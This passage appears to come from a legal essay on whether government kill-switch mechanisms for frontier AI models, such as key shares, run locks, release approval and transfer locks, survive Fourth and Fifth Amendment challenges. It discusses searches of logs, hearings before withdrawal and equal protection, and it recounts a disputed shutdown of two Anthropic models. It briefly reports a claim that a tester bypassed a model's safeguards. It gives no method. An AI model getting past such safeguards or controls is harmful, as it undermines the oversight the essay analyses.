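The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects companies as well as people. Holding a key share is probably not a search, because the share reveals nothing about the weights. The searches would occur when the agency demands things such as logs, training data, source code and access for evaluators before it contributes its share.

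The closest debate concerned proposals in the 1990s to make everyone deposit their encryption keys. Sullivan (1998) objected in *Privacy In The Digital Age* that such a law would compromise every citizen's privacy to catch a few criminals, the reverse of the usual constitutional procedure. Froomkin (1995), after reviewing then-recent cases in *The Metaphor Is the Key*, found it "far from obvious" that the courts would read the Constitution as forbidding such a law. A required key share is much easier to defend on this point, since it covers only a few companies and gives the government no way to read anything.

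Officials usually need some form of independent approval to inspect a business, though not evidence of a crime. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) applied this rule to records. The city required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to the police on demand. A hotelier who refused could get six months in jail. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records, by five votes to four, because hoteliers had to comply without first having a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker. The city could have fixed this with an ordinary administrative subpoena, a written demand that the recipient can challenge before obeying. Police worried about tampering could guard the records in the meantime.

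The Court makes an exception for industries so closely regulated that owners can't expect much privacy. In *Patel* it counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Frontier AI might meet that standard better than hotels, but it has no long history of close regulation. Even in the four industries, the government must show why surprise inspections are necessary, and the law must limit when they happen and what inspectors can examine.

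A company's right to object to a demand for records means little if the agency can punish the objection by letting the model stop. The rule suggested earlier for disputed conditions would keep an existing approval in force until a judge decides. That rule would have to cover demands for records too, to give the company the kind of review *Patel* requires.

The amount of data collected also matters, because a continuous copy of everything people ask a model would reveal trade secrets and customers' private lives, while a signed record of which program an enclave loaded reveals little. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month. The agency would face less legal risk if the company kept the logs and officials requested particular records when they had a reason.

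### Notice and a hearing

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't deprive anyone of property without due process, which generally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process a company gets, and when. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that existing procedures will lead to a mistake and the value of better ones, and the burden on the government.

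The company first needs an interest that the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university could decline to renew a lecturer's one-year contract without a hearing because he had no right to a second year. Mark and Scher therefore recommend AI licences that expire unless the developer renews them in time, so that the government does not create an indefinite entitlement. An agency with a run lock might argue that the company likewise has no right to tomorrow's session. That argument seems weaker than the university's, because the company owns the weights, whereas the lecturer's job belonged to the university. Federal law also normally keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application.

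The agency would normally have to give a company a hearing before withdrawing an approval it had granted. Mark and Scher rely on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Court ruled against Georgia for suspending uninsured drivers' licences after accidents without first considering whether the drivers might have been at fault. In an emergency, such as when Chicago seized rotten poultry in the early 1900s, the hearing can come later, but it must come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer as soon as his horse failed a drug test, but had to guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards.

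Anthropic had nothing like this in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and that the company took down both models within hours. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of these the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review points out. The two sides also disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. A neutral hearing could have settled much of this within days.

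National security doesn't remove the right to an explanation. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. A notice of refusal should similarly identify the model and the evidence, and explain what the company can do to regain approval. An agency that also uses the model would have trouble appearing impartial, so someone else should hold the hearing.

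A company might also complain that the agency had approved a rival's similar model. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with hacking skills comparable to Fable's and Mythos's. A single company can bring an equal-protection claim if officials treat it differently for no rational reason. Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed but advise regulators to document why they treat companies differently. Published standards would make those reasons easier to document.

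### The variants ranked by legal exposure

A run lock has the greatest legal exposure because one refusal can idle a whole business and officials would probably want regular access to logs. Release approval comes second because it directly controls what the public can use or download, although the property claim is weak since it resembles an ordinary product licence. A transfer lock has the least exposure because it leaves the company free to use its model and requires few inspections. But if a court treated any lasting share as an occupation of property, a transfer lock would become riskier than release approval, which involves no share.

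| Legal exposure | Variant | Property | Speech | Searches and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Run lock | Lasting share over all use; a long refusal could destroy most of a model's value | Weak claim for in-house use, stronger if the public loses access | Logs need review before compliance; each lapse could require a hearing |
| Middle | Release approval | Weak claim, since the company keeps in-house use and the rule resembles a pesticide licence | Strongest claim, especially against a ban on publishing weights; needs *Freedman* safeguards | Test data needed before release; less entitlement before the first approval |
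| Lowest | Transfer lock | Lasting share, but the company can keep using the model | Weak claim for private transfers, strong for publication | Few inspections; a refusal rarely interrupts existing business |
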